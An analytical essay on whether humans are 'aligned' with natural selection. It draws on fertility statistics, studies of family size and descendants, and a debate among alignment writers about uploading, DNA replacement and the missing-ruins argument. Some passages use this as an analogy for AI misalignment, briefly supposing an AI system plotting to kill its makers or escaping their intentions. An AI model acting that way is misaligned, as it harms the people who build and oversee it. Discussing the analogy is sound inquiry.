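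China has not published a fertility rate since 2022, when it was 1.07. Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026) gives 1.1 for 2024 and reports that births fell from 9.54 million that year to 7.92 million in 2025. If the number of women of childbearing age stayed the same, the 2025 rate would be about 0.91. The demographer Yi Fuxian estimates 0.97 or 0.98, according to 윤 (2026), in *‘0명대 합계출산율’ 중국, 최대 폭 인구 감소*. Another demographer, Liang Zhongtang, thinks the rate was already 0.7 or lower in 2024, according to Chosun Online's *中国の人口学者「中国の2024年合計特殊出生率は0.7以下」「実際の人口は14億人を割り込む」* (2026), but that seems too low unless the official birth counts are badly inflated. Even the official count for 2025 was well below the UN's projection of 8.7 million births, quoted in the Bank of Finland's *BOFIT Weekly Review 6/2026* (2026).

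South Korea had the world's lowest fertility rate in 2023, at 0.72, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. It has since recovered a little, to 0.8 in 2025 (0.63 in Seoul), according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and to 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes towards having children.

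Part of the low figure comes from timing. When women delay having children, this year's rate drops even if every woman eventually has as many children as before. The average age of South Korean mothers rose by 0.2 years in 2025. If all births were moving later at that pace, twelve months' worth of births would be spread over fifteen months, and the rate would be only four-fifths of what it would be without the delay. Dividing the rate of 0.8 children per woman by four-fifths gives a corrected rate of 1.0, which is still less than half of what would replace the population. This correction is rough, because the average age of mothers also depends on how many women there are at each age.

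### Two children can be few or many

A low birth rate lowers average absolute fitness, but selection depends on relative fitness. Take a woman who raises two children. If the average in her population is five, her relative fitness is

2 / 5 = 0.4

and if the average is 0.8, it is

2 / 0.8 = 2.5

To do as well in the first population as she does in the second, she would need twelve or thirteen children.

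Relative fitness averages 1 in both places, so we can't tell from the national birth rate alone whether anyone in the country has low relative fitness. We also need to know who has children and who doesn't.

A woman's relative fitness also depends on which population she is compared with. A South Korean woman with two children is far above the national average, but her relative fitness is only about 0.9 compared with the whole world, where the average is 2.2 children. Alleles compete within a population whose members have children with one another, and for most people that population is still much closer to a country than to the world. The global comparison matters more as more people migrate and marry across borders.

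Neither figure depends on how many children she could have raised. If she has the health and money for six, having two means forgoing two thirds of her possible offspring, however many her neighbours have. A fitness maximiser would not stop at two just because other people had stopped at one. So a relative fitness of 2.5 is a fair reply to the claim that she is failing by the standard of selection, but it doesn't make her a maximiser.

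### Do small families catch up later?

A woman who has two children instead of six might still be maximising her fitness if the two went on to have more children in total than the six would have had. The ornithologist David Lack made this argument about birds in the 1940s. A pair that lays too many eggs can't feed all the chicks, and may end up with fewer survivors than a pair that laid a moderate number. In a rich human society nearly all children survive, so the benefit of having fewer would have to come later, through education, money and better marriages.

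If a parent has *n* children and each has *g* children, the parent has *n* × *g* grandchildren. Someone who has two children instead of four has more grandchildren only if *g* more than doubles. That is unlikely in a society where most people have between zero and three children.

In *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness Among New Mexican Men?*, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues (1995) tested whether the number of grandchildren was highest at a moderate family size, close to the number of children men actually had. They used a representative sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque. The men with the most children also had the most grandchildren, even though children with more siblings got less education and earned less.

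If the advantages of a small family build up slowly, two generations may be too few to show them. In *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness*, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) used population registers to trace the families of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929 through four generations. Descendants of small families did better in school, were more likely to go to university and earned more, especially if the family had started out well off. But small families did not have more descendants in any later generation, and the number of children someone had strongly predicted how many descendants they ended up with.

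This is about as direct a test as one could hope for, and people with small families had fewer descendants. Like any observational study, it has the weakness that people who want large families may differ in other ways from people who don't, and may pass the preference on. If so, they have more grandchildren partly because their children also want large families. That would make it harder to predict how many descendants a particular couple would have if they changed their minds about family size, but small families would still produce fewer descendants.

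James Boone and Karen Kessler raised a more serious difficulty in *More Status or More Children?* (1999). They suggested that status might help a family leave more descendants only when rare disasters strike. If a famine comes once in several generations and the poor die first, a rich family with few children could have more descendants in the long run, even if it had fewer in every ordinary decade. We can't test this with data from four generations in twentieth-century Sweden, because the country had no famine and stayed out of both world wars.

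Xi Song, Cameron Campbell and James Lee (2015) reconstructed about 20,000 male lines of descent in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century China for *Ancestry Matters*. Lines founded by high-status men grew faster for the next 150 years, mainly because they were less likely to die out. This supports Boone and Kessler's claim that status helps a lineage survive, but it doesn't show their other claim, that having fewer sons was a good way to gain status.

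The best evidence for restraint comes from *Human Genealogy Reveals a Selective Advantage to Moderate Fecundity* (2019) by the economists Oded Galor and Marc Klemp. They used the genealogy of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800, and measured how easily a couple conceived by the time from the wedding to the first birth. The most fertile couples had the most children, but after several generations couples of moderate fertility had the most descendants. So the trade-off that Lack found in birds can occur in people. However, these couples were moderate by the standards of colonial Quebec, where a family of eight was not unusual. Nobody has found a population in which couples with one or two children left the most descendants.

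### Does status still bring children?

People who have fewer children often spend the time and money on their careers, which might make up for some of the lost descendants if high status reliably led to more of them. Anthropological evidence gives some reason to expect this, since powerful men in many societies had more wives and children. Daniel Vining argued in *Social Versus Reproductive Success* (1986) that the relationship had reversed in modern societies, with the better off having fewer children than the poor. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that tried to explain social behaviour by its effects on fitness.

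In *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993), Daniel Pérusse examined why higher status no longer brought men more children. He surveyed men in Quebec about their partners and how often they had sex, then estimated how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception. Status did not correlate with the number of children the men actually had, but it correlated strongly with the estimated number of conceptions, accounting for as much as 62 percent of the variation in some analyses. High-status men's sexual behavior would once have brought them more children, and Pérusse attributed the change to contraception and monogamy.

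His estimate relies on men's reports of their own sex lives, which are not especially reliable. It also assumes that people would have behaved the same way without contraception, although fear of pregnancy once gave women a strong reason to refuse sex. Still, his estimate separates the motive from the result better than a birth rate can.

Newer work from the Nordic countries gives a different picture, at least for men. These countries register everyone's income, education and children, so researchers can include people without children. A survey of parents can easily find that rich fathers have no more children than poor ones, but miss the poor men who never became fathers.

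In *The Relationship Between Life-Course Accumulated Income and Childbearing*, Martin Kolk (2022) added up the income that Swedes born from 1940 to 1970 received between the ages of 20 and 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort, and childless men had much lower incomes than fathers. Among women, the relationship was negative at first and gradually turned positive, largely because women with very low incomes in the later cohorts had few children.

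Education follows a similar pattern. Marika Jalovaara and colleagues (2019) compared Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries*. More educated men had more children, and the least educated men were the most likely to have none. Highly educated women used to have fewer children than other women, but this difference has disappeared everywhere except Finland. In the other three countries, the least educated women are now also the most likely to be childless.

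Income may be partly a result of having children, since new fathers may work harder and parents receive benefits. In *Cognitive Ability and Fertility Among Swedish Men*, Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) avoided this problem by using test scores that the army recorded at conscription, before most of the men had children. They compared brothers and found that men in the lowest category of scores had 0.56 fewer children than men with average scores, while men in the highest category had only 0.09 more.

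In some of the richest and best-recorded societies, men with more money have more children, so Vining's reversal isn't a general law of modern life. But the advantage seems to come mostly from richer men being less likely to be childless, and it is small compared with the number of children they could afford. The Nordic countries also have unusually generous parental leave and cheap childcare, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

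### Why people have fewer children

Modern contraception, the explanation that writers on AI give first, cannot have started the decline. Birth rates were already falling in France in the late eighteenth century and in most of western Europe in the late nineteenth, when couples relied on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. Modern contraception makes it much easier to have a small family, but people have to want one. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in fertility between countries.

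People's wishes don't fully explain low birth rates either. The Straits Times reports that in a 2024 government survey, South Koreans gave 1.89 as the ideal number of children, on average, more than twice the number they were having. It is hard to read that answer as a loss of interest in children, although stating an ideal commits no one to acting on it, and some of these people would not have two children under any realistic conditions.

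Better child survival explains part of the decline. Parents need four births to raise two children if they expect half to die, but only two births if they expect all to survive. A fall from four births to two would then leave the number of surviving children and average fitness unchanged. Better survival cannot explain why births keep falling from two to one, since by then there are hardly any child deaths left to prevent.

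Economists usually attribute falling birth rates to the cost of children. On a farm, a ten-year-old can help support herself by working, but in a city she needs a bedroom and at least eight more years of schooling, and the parent who looks after her gives up a wage. Kaplan and his colleagues thought this explained their own result. When skills pay well, parents have reason to invest more in each child, and parents who earn more have to invest more to keep their children at their own level, so a higher income need not lead to a larger family.

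Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick give a related explanation for the worldwide fall, which they admit is speculative. They suggest that modern life has made large families more expensive and reduced the economic and social disadvantages of staying childless. Qazinform reports that they also considered housing, economic uncertainty, government policy, changing norms and smartphones, and found none of them sufficient on its own. They found a long-term decline in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they examined, which is hard to explain by local causes.

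Part of the cost of raising children comes from competition for status, because how much schooling a child seems to need depends on how much other children get. Many South Korean parents pay for evening and weekend cram schools, and each family's spending puts pressure on the others. Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum (2024) modeled this competition in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*. In the model, fertility would be 28 percent higher if parents did not care how their children's education compared with other children's. Applied to the 2025 rate of 0.8, that would give about 1.02. If the model is roughly right, South Korea would have many more births without this concern for status, but its fertility would still be far below replacement.

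Families may also copy one another, or people they have only seen on television. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied this in *Soap Operas and Fertility*. The Brazilian network Globo reached different parts of the country at different times, and its soap operas mostly showed small families. Of the main female characters under fifty, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Births fell in areas that got the signal, most of all among poorer women. A new transmitter did not change any woman's costs, so it looks as if an idea of the normal family had spread. More recently, the social scientist Alice Evans has suggested that people who live more of their lives online form fewer couples, and [Re]Group finds this persuasive.

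Few studies test several of these explanations on the same people. In *A Model Comparison Approach Shows Stronger Support for Economic Models of Fertility Decline* (2013), Mary Shenk and colleagues did so in rural Bangladesh, where fertility had fallen very fast. They compared models based on mortality, on the costs and benefits of investing in children, and on the spread of new norms. The economic models did best, although the other factors also seemed to contribute. Results from one district in Bangladesh may not apply to Seoul or Bogotá, but they suggest that the costs of raising children deserve at least as much attention as the pill.

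The explanations affect the argument about drives differently. If contraception caused most of the decline, the sex drive is the one that has stopped leading to children. If competition did, an evolved drive is now reducing births. If parents are responding to the cost of children, they may be behaving as people always have.

### Did foragers do the same?

Sotala defends that last possibility in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argues that selection gave people something like a rule for deciding how many children to have, which weighs children against other things. Foragers have small families because children are a burden to them, while farmers have larger ones because children are an asset. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that modern wealth is returning people to forager ways. On this view the rule still works, and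 modern contraception has merely helped people in farming cultures, which have taboos against infanticide, get back to how things were.

Foragers did have fewer children than farmers, but their families were still large. *The Fertility of Agricultural and Non-Agricultural Traditional Societies* (1993), by Gillian Bentley, Tony Goldberg and Grażyna Jasieńska, reports that women in foraging societies averaged 5.6 births and women in societies with intensive farming averaged 6.6. The foraging average is seven times the South Korean rate.

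It is fairer to compare how many children grow up. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) compiled the available figures in *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation* and found that about half of children in foraging societies died before adulthood.

| | Births per woman | Share who reach adulthood | Children who reach adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 5.6 | about half | about 2.8 |
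| World now | 2.2 | about 95 percent | about 2.1 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 0.8 | nearly all | about 0.8 |

The middle row may give Sotala's view some support. If foragers had always raised 2.8 children per woman, their numbers would have grown by around 40 percent each generation, but the human population hardly grew before farming. Michael Gurven and Raziel Davison (2019) argued that periodic catastrophes must have wiped out the gains. Over the long run, then, women must have averaged only slightly more than two surviving children, which is close to the world average now. The bottom row is harder to reconcile with his view, because a forager population with 0.8 surviving children per woman would have died out in a few centuries.

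It is also doubtful how much of the forager pattern was deliberate. Forager women typically breastfeed for two or three years and have little body fat, both of which suppress ovulation, so births come several years apart without anyone planning it. Nancy Howell, who recorded the births of !Kung women in the Kalahari in the 1960s, counted about six cases of infanticide in 500 births, so infanticide can explain very little of the low !Kung average of fewer than five births per woman. Other groups, such as the Ache of Paraguay, killed many more children.

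The evidence is mixed on whether long gaps between births served fitness. Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated in *Bushman Birth Spacing* (1986) that a gap of about four years gave a !Kung mother the most surviving children, because she had to carry her food and her youngest child long distances. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado (1996) found no such optimum among the Ache, where the mothers with the most births had the most surviving children. David Lawson and colleagues (2012) found much the same in surveys from 27 African countries, where most people farm. Children in larger families died more often, but not often enough to cancel out the extra births, and women had considerably fewer children than would have given them the most survivors. The Ache and African results both weaken the idea of a finely tuned rule, although survival is only one of the things such a rule might have had to balance.

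Researchers can study the change Sotala describes more closely among the Agta of the Philippines, because some Agta still move from camp to camp while others have settled and taken up some farming. Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) found that settled women had more births and lost more children than mobile women, but still ended up with more living children. The shift towards larger families therefore raised fitness in this case. Better nutrition and earlier weaning probably contributed to the shift as much as people's preferences did.

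This makes the present unusual. The Agta who settled lost more children but still ended up with more surviving ones. Modern Swedes lose hardly any, and in the Uppsala records bigger families led to more descendants. If people in Stockholm or Seoul still follow the old rule, they are adjusting family size to the demands of raising children much as people always did, but doing so no longer brings them more descendants. Sotala may well be right that the rule hasn't changed, but that doesn't show that it still increases fitness, just as our unchanged drive for sugar doesn't show that biscuits are good for us.

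### How much has come apart

Whether a drive still leads individuals to have more children depends on the drive. Pérusse's study of men suggests that sexual success now has very little effect on how many children a man has, which is full decoupling. Status still leads Nordic men to have somewhat more children, but trying to pass status on to one's children leads people to have fewer. The wish for children is as closely tied to having them as ever, and probably more closely, since couples can now avoid most of the births they don't want. Some of the old drives therefore still lead to children, but the birth rate shows that, at present costs, they are not strong enough to outweigh the rest.

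People now have far fewer children than they could. The Hutterites, a farming religious community in North America that rejected birth control, averaged more than ten births per married woman in the first half of the twentieth century. By that standard, the world average of 2.2 is about a fifth of what healthy women can have, and the South Korean rate is less than a tenth. Most couples could not afford ten children, but many could afford one or two more than they have, and the Swedish and Albuquerque results give no reason to think that this would leave them with fewer descendants in later generations.

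The evidence is much weaker for humanity as a whole, which has not stopped propagating its genes. The human population is larger than ever, and the average woman still has about as many surviving children as women had over most of prehistory. If worldwide fertility has fallen below replacement at all, the shortfall is smaller than the measurement error.

A population can stay large for a long time after birth rates drop, because its size reflects past birth rates. It takes about 2.1 children per woman to keep a population steady. At South Korea's 2025 rate of 0.8, each generation is 38 percent as large as the one before. If the whole world had that rate for ten generations, 8.2 billion people would become about half a million, roughly twice the number of chimpanzees today. At 1.5 children per woman, there would be about 280 million. No one knows whether such rates can last for three hundred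 years, so these numbers are not forecasts. But in both cases the population would shrink even though people ate well, had sex, competed for status and loved the children they had.

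## The argument that success and gene propagation will come apart

Lower birth rates have not yet reduced the number of people alive. Soares, Insub and TekhneMakre think human genes may do much worse in the long run, because people will keep finding ways to get what they want that involve no copying of DNA. Their reasons are scattered across posts and comments, but put in order they make this argument:

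1. People pursue proxies, not gene propagation.
2. Technology keeps adding ways to satisfy the proxies without copying genes.
3. People take these options once they are cheap and safe.
4. Nothing reverses this in time.
5. So gene propagation will fall far below what human power would allow, perhaps to nothing.

There is good evidence that people pursue proxies for gene propagation. Most men don't donate to sperm banks, and the desire for sex worked as a proxy for having offspring only until people had contraception. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* uses the contraception example, as does a great deal of writing on AI.

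The claim about technology is true but one-sided. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, but in vitro fertilisation has produced more than ten million children, most of them for parents who couldn't easily have had any. Vaccines and clean water also kept alive the children parents wanted, who carry their genes. Anyone who predicts a collapse despite this record has to expect that options that don't copy people's genes will eventually be better, even for people who want children.

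In the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Steven Byrnes gave a reason to expect success and gene propagation to diverge. An agent that wants something merely correlated with fitness may or may not produce much fitness. The more it can invent technology and change itself and the world, the more situations it can reach in which the two are unrelated. For example, a Bronze Age couple who wanted a child with their eyes and temper could get one only by passing on their genes, but technology might create other ways.

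For the claim that people take such options, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the past. In the online material for their book, under the heading *So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?*, they write that humanity has accepted every technology that gave it more of what it likes, such as tasty food and sex without reproduction. "Humanity" covers a lot of variety here. Some couples refuse contraception, and some parents refuse vaccines that are cheap and about as safe as medicine gets. Cannell adds in a footnote that people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years, and the population has grown at least a hundredfold in that time. (Ancient condoms were neither cheap nor reliable, so this isn't quite a counterexample.)

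Whether anything would reverse the trend depends mostly on how quickly selection could favour people who turn the new options down.

The conclusion combines a weaker claim, that gene propagation will be well below what human power would allow, with a much stronger one, that it will fall to nothing. The weaker claim is already true, since many couples who could raise four children have one. The stronger claim would require practically everyone to choose options that leave no copies of their genes.

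### Fewer descendants, different descendants or none

People might go on having children in the usual way, but have few of them. The number of copies of human genes would then fall gradually, as it would if the whole world had South Korea's birth rate. The decline could stop at any point before people died out.

Another possibility is that people have descendants who don't carry their ancestors' DNA. Even if these descendants were numerous and remembered their parents fondly, and a census recorded rapid population growth, the number of copies of human genes could still drop to zero within a few generations.

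The last possibility is extinction. Insub's examples were nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, and he thought that people who used their intelligence to spread their genes would not have built weapons that endanger everyone's genes. That is doubtful, because a fitness maximiser has no stake in unrelated strangers, so two nations of fitness maximisers would have every reason to fear each other and arm. Extinction would also end food, sex, friendship and everything else that people want, so human success and gene propagation would end together rather than diverge.

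### What each thought experiment isolates

If everybody copied their minds into computers and reproduced there, as Insub imagined, gene propagation would end. But the choice to upload or not would be a poor test of what people care about, because uploading takes away the body along with the DNA. People might refuse because they doubt the copy would be them or because they want to keep their bodies, and others might accept because they are dying.

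Yudkowsky and Soares give a clearer example, a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and lengthens their healthy life, without changing their personality or causing harmful side effects. They think lots of parents would be thrilled to hear that their children had received it. They expect some people to refuse at first, but think nearly everyone would have the treatment once it was cheap and known to work.

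Since everything else stays the same or improves, a person who trusted the treatment but refused it would presumably be doing so for the sake of the DNA. The treatment has to reach the eggs and sperm to lower fitness, because the DNA in the rest of the body dies with its owner. A version that spared those cells would leave fitness unchanged, or even raise it by keeping parents healthy.

Some people insist that they care about their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of these people mainly want to outdo other people, and would compete over how many DNA-free children they had if such children became normal. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful may care about the genes themselves.

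Soares has also asked parents whether, if their children were going to move to silicon, they would protest that this destroyed almost everything of value. He thought they would probably go on loving the children just as much. This is very likely true, and adoptive parents already show that love doesn't depend on shared genes. But the children in his example exist before they give up their genomes, so we can't infer from their parents' love whether people who are still childless would choose to have a silicon child. Cannell's remark that adoption is a last resort is about that choice, so Soares's example doesn't rebut it.

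Insub's example of heavily edited embryos does involve a choice made before birth. How much less of their genome the parents would pass on depends on how many genes the doctors alter.

### How much an edited embryo would lose

A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Peter Visscher and colleagues (2025) calculated that changing around ten variants for each disease could greatly reduce a child's risk of illnesses such as diabetes and Alzheimer's. A more extreme edit might try to change all of the roughly 12,000 variants that Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022) found to affect height in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*.

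| | Letters that differ | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Edits against one disease | about 10 | 1 in 300 million |
| Edits to every known height variant | about 12,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| A typical person compared with the standard reference genome | 4 to 5 million | about 1 in 700 |
| A human compared with a chimpanzee | about 35 million | about 1 in 90 |

Even the child with 12,000 edits would differ from its unedited self far less than two strangers differ from each other.

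Most of the genome is the same in everybody, so it is fairer to look only at the places where people vary. At an edited place, the child has the allele that the doctors chose, whatever the parent has, so the parent's allele no longer predicts the child's. If doctors edit a fraction *f* of the variable places, the relatedness of parent and child becomes

½ × (1 − *f*)

With 12,000 edits among 4 million variable places, *f* is 0.003 and relatedness falls from 0.5 to 0.4985. If the edits also raised the child's expected number of offspring by 1 percent, the parent could expect to pass on more copies of their genes through that child than without the edits. A fitness maximiser would therefore accept Insub's offer too.

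This calculation treats all variable places alike, although most of them have no known effect and the doctors would pick ones that do. But they would replace one human allele with another, and the allele they chose would gain copies. Reducing a child's relatedness to that of a grandchild would take about 2 million edits. Insub also imagined engineers rewriting most of the genome, which amounts to replacing the DNA slowly.

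### How near the technologies are

Embryo editing is the closest of these technologies in 2026, and it is nowhere near 12,000 edits. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui tried to alter a single gene in the only three children publicly known to have been edited as embryos. The first two were born in 2018, and a court later sent him to prison. At least two American companies announced in 2025 that they would work on editing embryos, but many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The biotechnology company eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 edits by altering cells in a dish and then cloning them.

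Nobody has replaced the DNA of any animal with something else. In 2012 Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge showed that several artificial relatives of DNA, called XNAs, can store genetic information and pass it on in a test tube with the help of engineered enzymes, but no living cell keeps its genome in an XNA. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that physics seems to permit the treatment they describe.

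Uploading is at least as far away. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a working copy would require more than a wiring diagram. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue about one plan for uploading, a participant names "barcoding" certain proteins as the main obstacle. These proteins sit in the membranes of nerve cells and help determine how the cells respond to signals, so a scanner would need labels to tell them apart.

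Advanced AI might speed up all of this work. The one option that is close to existing would hardly affect gene propagation, and the two that would end it completely are still hypothetical.

### Would everybody go?

Cannell thought it ridiculous to rely so heavily on a future in which everyone uploads. Uploading may never be affordable for everyone, and even if it were, he doubted that everyone would choose it over having children. He argued that humans are too varied for that, and that industry and modern life still haven't reached some peoples. He expected biological humans to persist and perhaps spread through the solar system, while uploads spread further and faster into cold places where bodies can't live.

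If 999 in every thousand people uploaded, there would still be 8.2 million biological humans, about 75 times the average for the other great ape species. Cannell has said he would count even a few million people, in bodies or in detailed simulations, as a partial success. On the scale he chose, the argument fails unless practically nobody stays biological. TekhneMakre would compare the 8.2 million with the number there could have been if people had used their technology to multiply, and by that standard the loss would be enormous. Later numbers would depend on whether those who stayed biological had large families.

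Holdouts would also have to survive alongside much more powerful neighbours. Cannell pointed out that humans have not wiped out ants or bacteria, and that digital minds would have little use for planets like Earth. But ants and bacteria are favourable examples, since they are tiny, breed fast and mostly live where people don't mind them. Great apes have done much worse, mainly because people wanted their meat or their forests. A future civilisation short of energy or building material might want the holdouts' land.

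Diversity protects genes only when people choose separately. It doesn't help if one person or group can decide for everyone, or if a pandemic kills people regardless of their choices. Cannell accepts a version of this. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he imagined one medieval person suddenly taking over the world by magic and remaking it to suit their wishes. He put the chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50 and 90 percent, which he regarded as dangerously low. He is confident about the actual future because he expects power to remain spread among many people, who won't all depart from fitness in the same way.

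However, cheap and safe technologies may lead everyone to depart from gene propagation in the same direction, because people with different customs still share some preferences, such as not wanting their children to have leukaemia.

### Can a forecast be evidence?

Cannell objected mainly to the method, holding that only what has already happened is evidence. He thought it circular to predict that humans will go extinct or abandon their genes, and then use that prediction as an example of optimisation going badly wrong.

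He appealed to *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of learning that starts with every explanation a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and then adjusts the weights as observations come in, but never based on its own predictions.

TekhneMakre replied that people's stated and felt intentions are historical evidence about what they intend. We can already observe that people want things other than gene propagation, and we can infer what they will do once they have the power. One reader argued similarly that if you could look inside an AI system and saw that it was plotting to kill you, that would be strong evidence, even though you were still alive. Cannell agreed that observing the system's mental states would count as evidence, unlike merely predicting that it would kill you.

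This concession seems to settle the general question. Suppose a man has saved for thirty years and says he will spend all the money on a boat when he retires. His bank balance has risen every year, but it would not be circular to predict that it will fall. The prediction is based on what he says he wants, and it could be wrong, for instance if he always talks like this and never buys anything.

The charge of circularity does apply to some versions of the argument. One reader expected humans to end DNA-based life soon, largely because the people racing to build superintelligent AI are not doing it to spread their genes. If that forecast depends on AI escaping its makers' intentions, it can't also be a reason to expect AI to escape them. Predictions about uploading or DNA replacement don't have this problem, because someone could accept them and still expect AI to turn out well.

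Another reader turned the accusation on Cannell. If AI is as dangerous as some people believe, humans are doing a bad job of ensuring their own survival, so citing their success as reassurance about AI assumes that the danger isn't real. The objection is partly fair. Cannell can report that humans have done well so far without assuming anything about AI, but that record would be much less reassuring if humans were about to get themselves killed.

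The remaining question is how reliably present desires predict the future. Besides the neglect of sperm banks and the use of contraception, TekhneMakre cited people's revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of themselves, and some people's hope of ending the multiplication of DNA. A fitness maximiser would be delighted by a world of its own copies, so the revulsion is evidence that people are not fitness maximisers. The hope of leaving DNA behind is much rarer outside TekhneMakre's circle. The reader who expected the end of DNA-based life reported that nearly everyone whose views he knew wanted to transcend biology, but admitted that they were a peculiar sample. Cannell answered that such opinions are no better a guide to the future than the opinions of people in 1900 would have been to the world of 2023.

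Cannell's own goals are also evidence on this question. In the same discussion he wrote that "we'd hope that there is some decoupling eventually", since otherwise people would be fruitful and multiply forever. A reader replied that this hope was exactly the misalignment in question. Cannell conceded that he was somewhat misaligned with the spread of literal DNA molecules, but not completely, because he was about to have a child. He added that this didn't matter much because he was not a species. One person's hopes don't determine what a species does, but hopes like his would if most people came to share them and had the means to act on them.

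### Copies as a by-product of power

TekhneMakre also argued that the gene copies humans have made so far should not count as evidence of alignment, because power tends to produce copies no matter what people want the power for.

Suppose a species wants only to cover its planet with pyramids. At first it needs masons, so it has large families and feeds them well, and its population climbs for several thousand years. Then someone invents a machine that builds pyramids by itself, so the species no longer needs large families. The families were only a means of getting masons, but nobody could have learned this from the population figures. TekhneMakre advises looking at what people do when they no longer need the intermediate step.

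The idea is sound, but it only partly fits the human case. Much of the population growth of the past two centuries came from keeping children alive, and parents wanted those children for their own sake. The masons' parents would stop raising children once the machine arrived, but most people who no longer need children for farm work or support in old age still have them.

TekhneMakre can rightly answer that wanting living children is different from wanting to pass on DNA, and that the treatment Yudkowsky and Soares describe would satisfy the first wish while destroying the DNA. Population growth therefore gives some reason to expect that people will go on wanting descendants, but very little reason to expect that those descendants will still have DNA.

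### The missing ruins

Cannell did offer a test that relies only on evidence from the past. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argued that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find traces of species that had done so, such as intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished, the ruined cities of early elephants, or the remains of a whale civilization. He knows of no such traces.

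The trouble is that success should leave traces as well. If *N* earlier species had built civilisations and a fraction *f* of them had failed, we would expect

*N* × *f*

sets of ruins from the failures and *N* × (1 − *f*) civilisations that carried on, at least for a time. We find neither. The natural conclusion is that *N* is zero, and then we learn nothing about *f*, because zero times any failure rate is zero. It is like judging a new parachute safe because nobody has found the body of anyone who used it, when nobody has ever jumped with one.

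A reader of Cannell's post listed three explanations for the missing ruins. First, intelligent species may rarely go wrong in this way. Second, they may often go wrong, but be so rare that Earth has had only one. Third, intelligence may usually take a species beyond biology, so that each world goes through the transition once, and humans are going through it now. The reader favoured a mixture of the last two. If the third is right, we would see no ruins even if gene propagation were about to collapse.

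Humans might count as one trial and one success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few trials, would then put the chance of failure next time at one third, which is still high. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the human trial isn't over, and because we would not be here to observe a failure if our ancestors had become too clever to reproduce.

Cannell mentions this selection effect himself. He adds in a footnote that successful civilisations probably run many simulations of their own history, so people who find themselves in such a history are likely to be in one that ends well. That reasoning also assumes that descendants will exist and will want to simulate us, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

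Ruins might not have lasted anyway. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank considered how we could recognise an industrial civilisation that existed many millions of years ago. They argued that its cities would almost certainly be gone, and that the best remaining evidence would be unusual chemistry in a thin layer of sediment, which could look much like a natural episode of warming. A small or short-lived civilisation would be even harder to detect.

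Cannell tested for failure at the wrong time. He expected misalignment to appear around when a species first acquires culture and technology and its abilities jump. If the argument about proxies is right, trouble comes later, once there are good substitutes for having children in the usual way, such as mind uploading, which was impossible in ancient Uruk.

### What counts as a copy

If people do upload their minds or replace their DNA, whether gene propagation has failed depends on what we count as a copy of a gene. Byrnes pointed out that we can't settle this by looking at the past. The history of life fits the rule that evolution selects for copies in physical DNA molecules. It fits equally well if copies in an accurate simulation also count, or copies in any other molecule that does the same job, or under endless other rules. Every human gene copy so far has been made of DNA and sat inside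 a body, so humans have scored the same under all these rules. The scores would first differ in the futures that people are arguing about.

This resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word he invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue".

Cannell thought it obvious that the information matters, not the medium. He suggested that a posthuman civilisation would use some of its vast computing power to simulate its ancestors, which would preserve and multiply the information in human DNA. Byrnes objected that Cannell was relying on what seemed reasonable to him and needed to give an argument for preferring one rule over another.

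Biology gives Cannell some support. Influenza viruses keep their genes in RNA, a molecule closely related to DNA, and HIV copies its genes from RNA into DNA and back again in every cycle of infection. Biologists don't regard HIV as losing its fitness when its genes change molecule. The Price equation isn't specific to DNA, and applies to any variants that are copied and affect how many copies are made. If doctors moved everyone's genome into a new molecule letter for letter, and children inherited it as before, Hamilton's rule would still apply.

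If stored genetic information were enough, a single twenty-terabyte disk could hold several times as many human genomes as there are eastern gorillas. Each base pair takes two bits, so a genome fits into 750 megabytes and the disk could hold more than 26,000 of them. Cannell presumably means to count only information that is used, for example to build simulated people who have simulated children. An upload needn't contain any genetic information, since a working copy of a brain could run without a record of the genes that helped to build it.

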